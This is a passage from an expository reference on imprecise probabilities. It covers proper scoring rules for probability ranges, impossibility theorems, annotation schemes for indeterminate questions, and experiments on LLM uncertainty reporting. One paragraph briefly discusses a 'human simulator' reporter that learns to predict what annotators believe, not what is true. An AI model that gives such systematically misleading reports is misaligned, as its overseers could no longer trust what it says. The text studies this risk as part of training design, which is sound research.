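The best argument against C is that the usual reason for hedging is missing. We hedge because we may discover that we guessed wrong. A doctor who does not know whether a patient is alive gives up some benefit in one case to avoid a disaster in the other. But here the doctor already knows all the facts, and no later discovery could show that the expensive treatment was a mistake. If the patient counts as alive, the patient is owed the best care, and if the patient counts as dead, the money should go to people it can help. A doctor who chooses C therefore knowingly does the wrong thing on every admissible understanding of "alive". Williams thinks mind-making suits indeterminacy in the law, and courts often have to work this way. If it is unclear whether two people made a contract, a judge will usually decide that they did or did not, rather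 than enforce part of it.

The argument for C is that it matters how far an act falls short of the best, not only whether it does. C falls short by 4 on each precisification, while A and B each fall short by 10 on one of them. A rule that permits only acts that are best on some precisification ignores this difference. It would forbid C even if C were worth 9.99 on both. A hospital would find it very hard to explain to a patient's family why it had to reject such a treatment and choose arbitrarily between two others, each worth 10 on one precisification and 0 on the other.

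Responsibility for other people strengthens this argument. Alpha is risking only his own interests, and we usually let people be more careless with those. Williams points out that leaping in front of a train to save a child is heroic, but pushing somebody else in front of it is assault. He also mentions a principle of moral safety, the principle that if it would be wrong to bring something about, it is wrong to risk it. One could extend this principle from risky cases to borderline ones. If it would be wrong to leave a living patient untreated, it would also be wrong to leave untreated a patient who is not determinately dead. That would exclude B, and a matching concern about the people the money could have helped might exclude A.

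The case for C is even stronger when many people face similar choices. Suppose a hundred hospitals each have one such patient, and each picks A or B with equal probability. On average, fifty choose each option, for a total of 500 whether the patients count as alive or as dead. If every hospital chose C, the total would be 600 either way. The random policy does worse than C on both precisifications unless at least 60 hospitals make the same choice, which has a probability of about 6 per cent. The score does not prevent this shortfall, because each hospital has its own score.

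A defender of Williams could reply that the hospitals should agree on one precisification. They would then get 1,000 if it is the one we use to judge them and 0 if not, so C would no longer be better on both precisifications. This policy is consistent, and it may be right where people mainly need a common rule, as with contracts. But it makes the treatment of a hundred patients depend on a choice that nobody can justify over its opposite. For someone responsible for those patients, C seems more sensible, and a theory that forbids it is too demanding.

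Maximality allows C without requiring it, which seems about right for these numbers. But the rule is too lenient if it considers only the three acts, because it would permit C even if C were worth 1. As with the 40 cents and the two tickets, the solution is to add a coin toss between A and B. The toss is worth 5 on each precisification, so it excludes any compromise worth less than 5. C is worth 6, so it passes this test, and the doctor can see this without having a credence of 0.5 that the patient is alive.

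## A forecaster who reports a range: whether sets can be trained

A set of probabilities is useful to a doctor or a diamond's owner only if someone can supply it. Developers usually train an AI system by adjusting it over many examples to reduce a numerical penalty on its answers. The system then tends towards the answers with the lowest penalty, so developers can train it to report sets honestly only if some penalty is lowest for the honest set. Such penalties have long existed for single probabilities.

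### The quadratic score

Suppose a forecaster reports a number *r* as the probability of rain tomorrow. The quadratic score, or Brier score, is a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if it rains and *r*² if it stays dry. A forecaster with credence *p* in rain expects a penalty of

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The report affects only the first term on the right, which is 0 if *r* = *p* and positive otherwise. A forecaster with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6, 0.25 for reporting 0.7 and 0.40 for reporting 1. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters never expect a better score from reporting something other than their actual credence, and strictly proper if they always expect a worse one.

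Some natural penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the distance from the truth, 1 − *r* for rain and *r* for no rain, the same forecaster expects 0.6 − 0.2*r* and does best by reporting 1. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a betting game with the same flaw. A bookmaker must name one price at which to buy or sell a bet, and the customer already knows the outcome. The customer always chooses the winning side, so a bookmaker with any credence above 0.5 should name a price of 1. Bruno de Finetti recommended scored forecasts over betting prices partly because they remove some of these incentives to misreport.

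Training with a strictly proper penalty pushes a system's reports towards the observed frequencies. Suppose a system cannot tell certain days apart, and it rains on 60 per cent of them. If the system reports *r* on all of them, its average quadratic penalty is (*r* − 0.6)² + 0.24, so training pushes *r* towards 0.6. With the distance penalty, training would push *r* towards 1.

For people, the guarantee depends on their attitude to risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that the quadratic rule is not proper for a risk-averse forecaster, who has a reason to move the report towards 0.5, where the penalty is 0.25 whatever the weather. Ordinary training avoids this problem because it minimises the average penalty.

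### Scoring the range from 0.5 to 0.7

Now suppose the forecaster's opinion about rain is the whole range from 0.5 to 0.7. The quadratic score extends to a range in several obvious ways. The table gives the penalty if it rains and then the penalty if it doesn't.

| Penalty for a range | 0.5 to 0.7 | Exactly 0.6 | 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That of its midpoint | 0.16, 0.36 | 0.16, 0.36 | 0.25, 0.25 |
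| The average over its members | 0.163, 0.363 | 0.16, 0.36 | 0.333, 0.333 |
| That of its least accurate member | 0.25, 0.49 | 0.16, 0.36 | 1, 1 |
| That of its most accurate member | 0.09, 0.25 | 0.16, 0.36 | 0, 0 |

The first rule gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the honest range to 0.6. Under the second and third, 0.6 scores better whatever the weather turns out to be. The fourth keeps rewarding wider ranges, so a forecaster who always reports "0 to 1" is never penalized.

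A cleverer formula would not help. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, generalised the quadratic score to forecasts that consist of a lower and an upper probability. In 2012 they proved that no continuous, real-valued score for such forecasts is strictly proper. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, strengthen the result and show that five assumptions cannot all hold:

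- The penalty is a single number, possibly infinite.
- It depends only on the report and on whether it rains.
- Ranges with nearly the same ends have nearly the same penalty.
- If one report does at least as well as another whatever the weather, anyone who considers the second rational must consider the first rational too.
- A rational forecaster considers only their own opinion rational.

The last assumption is the counterpart of strict propriety. The proof first shows that no two ranges can have the same penalty for rain. Suppose 0.5 to 0.7 and some other range shared that penalty. One of the two would do at least as well as the other in dry weather, and so at least as well in any weather. A forecaster whose opinion was the other range would then have to consider both rational, which contradicts the last assumption.

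The second step uses the fact that a range has two ends. We can plot every range as a point on a graph, with its lower end as one coordinate and its upper end as the other. Any three points have different rain penalties, so one penalty lies between the other two. The penalty changes continuously, so every path from the point with the lowest of the three penalties to the point with the highest must pass through a point with the middle one. But only one point can have that penalty, and a path can go around it. This contradiction proves the theorem.

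Single probabilities avoid the problem because they lie on a line, where you can't get from one side of a point to the other without passing through it. Giving up continuity is unattractive, because Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove that the penalty would have to be discontinuous in every region of the map, however small. James Joyce prefers to give up the requirement of a single number, so that an imprecise opinion has an imprecise degree of accuracy. This may be a reasonable account of accuracy, but standard training needs a single number to reduce.

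Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler drop the last assumption. They require only that a rational forecaster consider their own opinion rational, though the forecaster may consider other opinions rational too. Many scores satisfy this weaker condition, but they prove that under further plausible conditions, each set receives exactly the same penalties as some single credence between its lower and upper probabilities. The midpoint rule in the table is an example. They acknowledge that this rule would be useless to an experimenter, since a person with the range [0, 1] could report 0.5 without any extra penalty.

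Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that scores for sets are continuous. She assumes that sets and single credences both score between 0 and 1 (higher is better), that scores for single credences vary continuously across this range, and that no credal set is dominated. One opinion dominates another if it does better in some case and no worse in any. Suppose the set from 0.5 to 0.7 scores 0.84 if it rains. Some single credence must also score 0.84 if it rains, because the scores for single credences take every value from 0 to 1. If the set and that credence scored differently if it stays dry, one would dominate the other, so they must score the same in that case too.

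Replacing the numerical scores with something less exact does not make every range defensible. Here Schoenfield assumes that accuracy depends only on the person's confidence in each claim and on which claims are true. A range centred on 0.5 gives heads and tails the same confidence, so it is equally accurate whichever side lands. If the range were more accurate than a credence of 0.5 when the coin lands heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin lands tails, and so would dominate that credence. This second argument does not apply to the range from 0.5 to 0.7, which is not centred on 0.5.

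Schoenfield concludes that if all norms of belief derive from the pursuit of accuracy, none of them can require imprecise credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply, in effect, that the reasons for using sets concern the weight of the evidence, not accuracy. That seems right as a defence of credal sets, but it offers little hope of training a forecaster to report them, because a score computed from the weather measures only accuracy.

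Later philosophers have looked for measures that treat sets more favourably. According to *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, only some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule recommend imprecision. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, object that standard accuracy-based approaches let a person switch between a range and a single credence without new evidence. On their alternative, people may move arbitrarily from a range to a single credence but not back. A developer would also want to prevent the move to a single credence, since a system that makes it no longer reports its range.

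### A random rule for combining the range

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) attribute the impossibility to leaving out the person who will act on the forecast. They first prove another negative result, that a proper score for sets must give every report the same value and so cannot reward honesty. A score is proper here if, under every probability in the forecaster's set, the honest report's expected score is at least as good as any other report's.

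At a probability of 0.6, the report "0.5 to 0.7" must have an expected penalty no higher than that of "0.6", because 0.6 is a member of the set. But a forecaster whose credence is exactly 0.6 must expect "0.6" to do at least as well as the range, so the two reports have the same expected penalty at 0.6. By the same reasoning, the range must have the same expected penalty as the honest exact forecast at every other member. The expected penalty of any one report changes along a straight line as the probability of rain changes, so the expected penalties of the honest exact forecasts must also lie on a straight line. Under the quadratic rule they are 0.25 at 0.5, 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.21 at 0.7, but a straight line would require 0.23 at 0.6. A score that met the requirement for every range would need a straight line for exact forecasts from 0 to 1, and then the choice of report would make no difference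 to the expected penalty.

Singh and colleagues therefore let the decision-maker announce how they will combine the members of the set. The forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a share of whatever the decision earns. Announcing a single rule is not enough, because if the decision-maker will use the midpoint, then "0.6", "0.5 to 0.7" and "0.4 to 0.8" all lead to the same decision and the same payment.

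Their solution is to choose the rule at random after the forecaster has reported. When reporting, the forecaster knows only how likely each rule is. For a range, each rule puts weight *w* on the upper end and 1 − *w* on the lower end. In an example worked out for this reference, the weight will be 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and the decision-maker's loss is the quadratic penalty. The forecaster evaluates each report by applying the same weight to their own range, which gives a credence of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7.

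| Report | Penalty expected if *w* = 0 | If *w* = 1/2 | If *w* = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.233 |
| Exactly 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.240 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.240 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.350 |

The honest range does best. A range that is too narrow or too wide can match it at the midpoint, but not at both ends. Singh and colleagues prove the general result for random weights that could take any value, provided the decision-maker has a unique best action for every probability.

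An important limit of the construction is that Singh and colleagues treat two sets with the same convex hull as the same opinion. Their score therefore cannot distinguish a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is either 0.5 or 0.7 from one who also allows every value in between. For the recut diamond, it would treat {0, 1} and [0, 1] as the same answer, which confuses indeterminacy with total ignorance. A labelled set avoids this confusion.

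The forecaster must also already have a range and be willing to evaluate it with the decision-maker's weight. A system in training does not start with a range or evaluate one this way. It receives penalties that depend on the weather. If it rains on 60 per cent of days that look alike, the average penalty with the same three weights is 0.247 for "0.5 to 0.7" and 0.240 for "0.6". The ranking reverses because the real frequency replaces the forecaster's own range in the calculation. If developers used this score as a training penalty, they would therefore train the system not to report the range. (This calculation is also original to this reference.) Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

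### Asking which forecasts are acceptable

Schervish and colleagues apply an ordinary strictly proper score to single forecasts instead of scoring sets. The forecaster identifies which single forecasts their decision rule permits under that score. What we can learn from these forecasts depends on the rule.

| Forecaster's set | Permitted by E-admissibility | Permitted by maximality | Permitted by maximin |
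|---|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Only 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Only 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

E-admissibility recovers the set exactly, including any gaps, because each member's best forecast is its own probability. Maximality fills in the gaps, so if the set contains only 0.5 and 0.7, it also permits 0.6. That forecast is not the best for either member, but any change that improves it for one makes it worse for the other. Schervish and colleagues want to keep the gaps because averaging can make independent events appear dependent, as with the two vaults. Under the quadratic score, maximin permits only the point in the hull closest to 0.5. With another strictly proper score that Schervish and colleagues construct, a maximin forecaster whose range is 0.5 to 0.7 would report about 0.577 instead of 0.5.

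This method could in principle recover {0, 1} for a recut diamond, if the forecaster uses E-admissibility. That rule worked poorly for the two insurance contracts, but here it preserves the information we want by excluding compromise forecasts between 0 and 1. But the score applies to one forecast at a time and does not penalise a false list of acceptable forecasts. A forecaster with the range from 0.5 to 0.7 could submit 0.6 every time, and nobody could tell from the scores that other forecasts had been acceptable.

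### Training on mixed labels

A forecast of rain can be scored against the next day's weather. But if a jeweller has recut the diamond, no later event will settle whether it is the same diamond, so developers would have to use labels from human annotators instead. The following results about training on such labels are original to this reference.

Suppose the annotators know what happened to each stone, while the system must answer from weaker evidence. As in the first diamond example, that evidence supports probabilities of 0.6 for untouched, 0.3 for recut and 0.1 for stolen. Some annotators go by form and others by material, but nobody records which. Let *w*ₖ be the share who use precisification *k*, and suppose this share is the same for every kind of stone. A randomly chosen label is then "yes" with probability

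*m* = the sum of *w*ₖ*p*ₖ(yes) over all precisifications *k*.

The expected quadratic penalty for an answer *r* is (*r* − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*), so training pushes the answer towards *m*. Any other strictly proper score is also optimised by answering *m*. With equal numbers of annotators on each side, *m* = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, a probability that neither precisification gives. With the same split, the system learns to answer 0.5 for a stone that is certainly recut.

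This is a correct prediction of what the next annotator will say, so the scoring rule has worked as intended. But the number depends on whom the developers hired and how they handle disagreement.

| How developers choose the labels | Answer the system learns |
|---|---|
| One random label per stone, half the annotators go by material | 0.75 |
| One random label per stone, 80 per cent go by material | 0.84 |
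| The majority label, 80 per cent go by material | 0.90 |
| Only stones on which all annotators agree | 0.86 |

The system's evidence about the stone is the same in every row. Majority voting adopts the material precisification without disclosure, assuming each stone has enough annotators that the majority reliably goes by material. Discarding disputed stones removes every recut stone from the training data, so the system learns the probability that a stone is untouched given that nobody recut it, which is 0.6/0.7. The system also gets no training on recut stones, the only kind for which the question is indeterminate.

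### Training on separate labels

Now suppose each stone has two labels, one by form and one by material, and the system reports a probability for each. Let *r*ₖ be its report for precisification *k*, and let *y*ₖ be 1 if the label is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Developers can use the penalty

the sum of *c*ₖ(*r*ₖ − *y*ₖ)² over all precisifications *k*,

where each weight *c*ₖ is positive. The expected penalty is a sum of separate terms, and each is smallest when *r*ₖ = *p*ₖ. So the labelled set "form 0.6, material 0.9" is the unique best report. With both weights equal to 1, it has an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, compared with 0.375 for reporting 0.75 twice. The weights make no difference to the best report, unlike the shares of annotators in the previous case.

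The mathematical step is standard, and Schervish and colleagues use the same kind of sum to score forecasts of many events at once. The sum avoids the impossibility results because each number in the labelled set is an exact credence in a claim with a definite answer, such as "The stone is in the vault and has its original cut". Those results concern several probabilities for one claim, all scored against a single outcome. If the system were also unsure how likely theft was, and reported "form 0.5 to 0.6", the impossibility would return for that range. Separate labels therefore make it possible to train the part of a set that comes from indeterminacy, but not the part that comes from ignorance.

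Developers must score the reports separately before adding the scores. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows what can go wrong otherwise when an AI agent gives its probability of success at each step of a task. In one example, the probability is 0.5 at the first step and then becomes either 0.7 or 0.3. If the rule scores only the lowest number the agent has reported, it still scores an honest agent on 0.5 after the probability rises to 0.7. An agent that reported 1 at the first step does better if the probability rises and no worse if it falls. For the diamond, scoring only the lower of the two probabilities would let the system report anything from 0.6 to 1 for material. Scoring their average would make "form 0.5, material 1" as good as the honest report.

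As before, "form 0.5, material 0.5" could mean either an even chance of theft or an even chance of two kinds of tampering. If annotators label every stone on both precisifications, developers can add a third question, whether the two labels differ, and score it the same way. The honest answer is 0 in the theft case and 1 in the tampering case. This also trains the system to give the probability that a case is borderline, at least as far as the listed precisifications reveal it.

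### What separate labels cost

Someone has to write the list of precisifications first. For "the same diamond", two or three may be enough, but for "healthy" or "safe" it is much harder to say what belongs on the list. The instructions for each one also have to be definite enough to follow. If "material" does not specify how much carbon must remain, annotators will apply different thresholds, and the system will again learn an average, this time within the "material" precisification.

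Annotators would have to provide 100,000 labels to label 10,000 stones under each of ten precisifications. Developers could reduce this to 10,000 by choosing one precisification at random for each stone, recording it, and scoring only the report for that precisification. Reporting the honest labelled set would still be optimal, but developers could no longer tell from the data how often the answer for the same stone differs between two precisifications.

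Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to ask annotators only what physically happened. If they can sort stones into untouched, recut and stolen, the system can learn probabilities for those states, and anyone can calculate the form and material answers from them. A new precisification then needs no new labels, as long as it depends only on those states. This works well for diamonds, where a few states cover the relevant differences. For a word like "toxic", people may be unable to describe the relevant differences without using the word itself or something equally vague.

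None of these methods helps with cases that people cannot check. Suppose a thief leaves a perfect fake, and the annotators, who see only the camera footage, label it "form yes, material yes". Training then rewards the system for agreeing with them. A human simulator, the reporter that predicts what people would believe, can learn to predict their answers on every precisification, and would then produce a labelled set that was wrong throughout. The mathematical result guarantees only honest predictions of the labels, so it guarantees honest answers about the diamond only where the labels are right. Separate labels do solve a different problem. Without them, even annotators who knew everything about a recut stone could teach the system to answer 0.5.

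### Letting annotators give more than one answer

Researchers who evaluate AI systems already face a version of this problem. Companies often use one language model to judge another's output, for example to decide whether a comment is toxic. They choose a judge by comparing its ratings with human ones, usually after combining several people's answers into a single "gold label". An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, describes two reasons why there may be no single correct label. An instruction may be ambiguous because it gives too little context to show what its writer meant, or a concept such as "stereotype" may be vague. More context could resolve the ambiguity, but not necessarily the vagueness.

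*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of collecting human ratings. In a forced-choice task, raters must choose one option. In a response-set task, they select every option they consider reasonable, which may be both "yes" and "no". The study covers nine language models, used as judges on eleven rating tasks. A judge chosen for its agreement with forced-choice ratings could perform up to 31 per cent worse than one chosen using response sets.

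Their explanation is that people and models may break ties differently. Suppose human raters consider both answers reasonable for 30 of 100 comments, but say "toxic" when they have to choose. Judge A agrees that both answers are reasonable for those 30, but says "not toxic" when forced to choose. Judge B considers only "toxic" reasonable for all 30. If both judges agree with the raters about the other 70, forced choice gives B a perfect score and A only 70 per cent. Comparing response sets reverses the result, because A marks the same 30 comments as borderline that the raters do, while B marks none.

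Guerdan and colleagues model the forced choice as the last of three stages. Each rater has a stable response set, the options they would consistently accept after careful thought. Mistakes may change which options they select, and a forced choice then reduces the selection to one. The authors prove that if raters make errors and break ties at the same rates, the forced choices can be calculated from the stable response sets and these rates. Inferring the response sets from the forced choices requires further information about how raters choose. So collecting more forced choices would not reveal how many comments were borderline.

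Response sets could also provide training data without a list of precisifications. The following application to the diamond is original to this reference. Suppose annotators select "yes" if the stone is untouched, "no" if it was stolen and both if it was recut. Whether an annotator will select "yes" has a definite answer, and so does whether they will select "no", so developers can train a probability for each with the quadratic score. If the probabilities are 0.6 for untouched, 0.3 for recut and 0.1 for stolen, the system learns 0.9 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". Subtracting 0.4 from 1 gives 0.6, so Lawry's belief pair is 0.6 and 0.9.

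Like the belief pair, the method cannot distinguish a recut stone from one with new atoms, because an annotator who selects both answers does not say which meaning supports which answer. Annotators might also select both because they cannot tell what happened to the stone, so the instructions would have to offer "I don't know" as a separate answer.

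## Language models that give probability ranges: two experiments

Developers can get a range of probabilities from a language model without a special scoring rule, either by asking the model for a lower and an upper number or by fine-tuning several versions of it and comparing their probabilities. Two groups of researchers published experiments of these kinds in 2026. In both, the width of the range represents gaps in the model's information, not the lack of a determinate answer.

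### Asking for prices and ranges

The usual way to judge how far to trust a chatbot's answer is to ask it how confident it is. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that one confidence figure is not enough. Their example is a multiple-choice question about which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with the options England, Wales, the United Kingdom and India. England and Wales hosted it together, and both belong to the United Kingdom, so three of the four options are defensible. If a model gives "England" a probability of 0.5, that figure alone doesn't show whether the model is uncertain because other options are also defensible or because it has little information about cricket.

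Yang and colleagues therefore measure two kinds of uncertainty. "First-order" uncertainty arises when a question has more than one correct answer. "Second-order" uncertainty is the rest, which better information could reduce. They use betting prices to measure first-order uncertainty and three other methods to measure second-order uncertainty.

| Method | What the model gives for each possible answer | Uncertainty score |
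|---|---|---|
| Betting prices | The most it would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the answer is correct | Entropy of the prices |
| Probability ranges | The smallest plausible and the largest defensible probability | Width of the range |
| Repeated probabilities | One probability in each of several runs, or from each of several models | Highest minus lowest |
| Possibility | How plausible the answer is, from 0 to 1, with an extra score for "some other answer" | Second-highest score divided by the highest |

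Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread across the answers. It is 0 if one answer has all the probability and 1 bit if two answers have 0.5 each. For a whole question, the score for a set of ranges is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. If the ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 for England, 0.3 to 0.5 for Wales and 0 to 0.1 for each of the others, the score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Possibility scores do not have to add up to a fixed total, so a model can raise its score for "some other answer" without lowering its scores for the listed answers.

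The prompt for betting prices tells the model to consider "reasonable alternative interpretations of the question". The prompt for ranges does not mention interpretations.

The betting prompt requires the prices to add up to one dollar, but it also says that several answers may be equally correct. If "England" and "Wales" are both correct, both bets pay out, so a fair price for each is a dollar. The model must instead split one dollar between them. The prices therefore show how the model divides its support among the answers, which can differ from how likely it thinks each one is to be correct.

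### Shifting letters

The amount of ambiguity in a real question is unknown, so Yang and colleagues began with an artificial task. They showed GPT-5-mini examples of words altered by a hidden rule and asked it to apply the rule to a new word. The rule moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes NCCYR and then RNCCY. In the examples, each letter of the result also has some chance of being in lower case. The grading ignores case, so "RNCCY" and "rNCcY" are both correct.

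The researchers could separately vary the amount of noise, through the chance of lower case, and how much the model could learn about the rule, through the number of examples. They first gave the model 80 examples and raised the chance of lower case from 0 to 0.5, with 25 runs that combined different examples and random seeds. The uncertainty scores from betting prices and from an ordinary confidence question both rose roughly in a straight line. The widths from ranges and from repeated probabilities stayed nearly flat. The possibility score responded somewhat to the noise, then levelled off.

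Then they fixed the chance of lower case at 0.25 and varied the number of examples from none to 80. As the model saw more examples, its error rate fell and the range for its answer narrowed. The ordinary confidence score did not fall with the error rate.

### Tests on real questions

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three collections of questions. AmbigQA and MAQA contain open-ended questions, some with several accepted answers. MMLU-Pro contains harder multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each. The researchers drew 200 questions from each collection and repeated every test five times.

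The table shows how well each method detected wrong answers to questions with only one correct answer. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, MAQA | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini, MMLU-Pro | Gemini, MAQA | Gemini, AmbigQA |
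|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
| Probability ranges | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Repeated probabilities | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |
| Possibility | 0.874 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.678 |

Asking GPT-5 for a range worked about as well as asking it for a confidence figure. Asking Gemini for a range instead improved the score by 0.04 to 0.05. Repeated probabilities worked best for GPT-5, but for Gemini on AmbigQA they worked worse than a confidence figure. Overall, ranges were the most reliable method by a modest margin.

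Betting prices distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones better than the other methods tested, including asking the model outright how likely the question was to be ambiguous. But the chart of these results only goes up to about 0.7, so the task is still hard. When a question might be ambiguous and the model might also be ignorant, multiplying the price score by one of the second-order scores detected wrong answers better than the existing methods did.

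On AmbigQA, the model's own answer was usually the one with the highest lower probability, which is the maximin choice. It matched the answer with the highest upper probability less often.

### What the flat widths show

Under the proposal for indeterminate questions, the set includes a probability for each meaning of the question. Yang and colleagues instead represent ambiguity in the single-valued prices and lack of knowledge in the width of the range. The flat widths show that GPT-5-mini's answers followed this division in the letter task. This result is not evidence against the proposal, because nobody asked the model for a separate probability under each meaning.

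In the letter task, whether the next R appears in lower case is a matter of chance with a definite outcome, so this noise is not indeterminacy either. A labelled set would also give it a single number, so both approaches predict that the width will stay the same.

AmbigQA comes closer, because many of its questions have several distinct readings. But if "ambiguous" means having more than one correct answer, then "Name a country that borders France" is ambiguous, although nothing about it is indeterminate. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a word can be both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" could refer to emotional harm or another kind. Even after a reader has settled on emotional harm, it may be unclear whether a particular remark caused any, and tests that count accepted answers do little to measure this vagueness.

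The diamond shows what the prices and ranges would leave out. Suppose a model follows the instructions of Yang and colleagues perfectly when someone asks whether the diamond is still in the vault. (This comparison is original to this reference.)

| What the model knows | Price of "yes" | Range for "yes" | Labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has recut the stone | $0.50 | 0.5 | Form 0, material 1 |
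| A thief had a known even chance of taking it | $0.50 | 0.5 | Form 0.5, material 0.5 |
| Nothing about whether a thief took it | $0.50 | 0 to 1 | Form 0 to 1, material 0 to 1 |

The range identifies the model that knows nothing. But the recut diamond and the even chance of theft get identical reports, so readers can't tell the two cases apart, just as they can't with a midpoint credence. Applying the range score to the labelled set for the recut diamond would cause the opposite mistake. "Yes" and "no" would each have a lower probability of 0, so the score would be 1 − 0 = 1, and a model that knew everything about the stone would appear as ignorant as possible.

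The experiment gives the proposal some indirect support. GPT-5-mini separated two sources of uncertainty in a controlled task, and a model that could not separate them at all would be unlikely to produce a useful labelled set. Yang and colleagues point out that the method depends on the model recognising the alternative answers, because a model cannot report an ambiguity it fails to detect. They also cannot fully verify their assumption that the numbers a model gives are roughly rational.

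### Five adapters on one model

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) build a credal set from several fine-tuned versions of a model, rather than asking the model to describe its uncertainty. Each version uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the model's original weights stay fixed. The researchers trained five adapters for each model on the same task. The adapters differed in size, learning rate, the parts of the network they modified and the random sample of examples they were trained on.

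Each of the five adapters gives every possible answer a probability, and the lowest and highest of these form the range for that answer. Averaging the probabilities would hide disagreements between the adapters, because five adapters that each strongly prefer a different answer can have the same average as five that all divide their probability evenly among the answers.

The system then applies interval dominance, the most permissive of the four decision rules compared for Elga's bets. This rule eliminates an answer only if its highest probability is below the lowest probability of some alternative. The system returns every answer that remains, whether one or several. Developers do not have to choose a confidence threshold.

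One of their examples uses a passage about Diwali that mentions families preparing special holiday meals. The question is what the families make for the event. The table gives the probabilities that five adapters on Llama-3.1-8B assign to four possible first words of the answer.

| First word | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Adapter 4 | Adapter 5 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
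| special | 0.684 | 0.029 | 0.245 | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.029 | 0.938 |
| Special | 0.222 | 0.847 | 0.666 | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.847 |
| food | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.044 |
| They | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.037 |

The largest number in the "Lowest" column is 0.029. All four words have a highest probability above that, so the system returns all four. The adapters mostly give the same answer but differ in whether they capitalize its first letter.

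"Food" and "They" are on the list only because interval dominance compares ranges, which don't show which probabilities came from the same adapter. Every adapter gives "special" a higher probability than "food", and "Special" a higher probability than "They". Maximality compares the answers adapter by adapter, so it would leave only the two spellings of "special". Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that interval dominance is the most conservative of the standard rules, and they use it because it needs only the ranges.

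For open-ended questions, the system also writes out complete answers and uses the adapters to identify which ones mean the same thing. In the Diwali example it found five phrasings, which all five adapters classified as equivalent. The adapters gave this group a total probability of between 0.776 and 0.872. Each adapter assigned the remaining probability, at most 0.224, to answers that the system had not written out. Even if all of that belonged to one other answer, the group would still be more probable, so the system gave a single answer with a confidence of 0.776. The reference answer, "special holiday meals", was one of the five phrasings.

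### How often the system gives one answer

Manchingal and colleagues tested adapters on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice science tests. CoQA contains questions about a passage, and TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, with or without a supporting passage. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result among the three models.

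| Test | Questions that got a single answer | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 83–91% | 95–98% |
| ARC-Challenge | 73–89% | 91–93% |
| CoQA | 31–48% | 91–96% |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 24–46% | 95–96% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 1–6% | 94–100% |

If the system had always given its best guess, its accuracy on CoQA and on TriviaQA without a passage would have been only 56 to 78 per cent. The rule therefore selects questions that the model can answer. The system rarely gave a single answer on TriviaQA with a passage, largely because the adapters had learned to format their answers differently.

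Most of the benefit comes from having several adapters. On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers also averaged the same five adapters and used the average to answer the same number of questions, starting with those it was most certain about. Interval dominance was at most 1.7 percentage points more accurate than this average, and for Gemma on OpenBookQA it was slightly less accurate. Interval dominance also determines when to stop giving single answers, without a threshold that someone has to tune.

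To test this decision, the researchers replaced the CoQA passages with wrong ones. The share of questions that got a single answer fell from 31–48 per cent to 4–8 per cent. This is a good result, because the system had no other warning that the evidence was bad. But only about 11 of the 37 single answers it still gave across the three models were correct.

The results were different on OpenBookQA, where the share of single answers fell from 87–92 per cent to 65–71 per cent when the researchers corrupted the supporting fact, and 89–96 per cent of those answers were correct. Presumably the models knew enough science to answer many of the questions without the fact.

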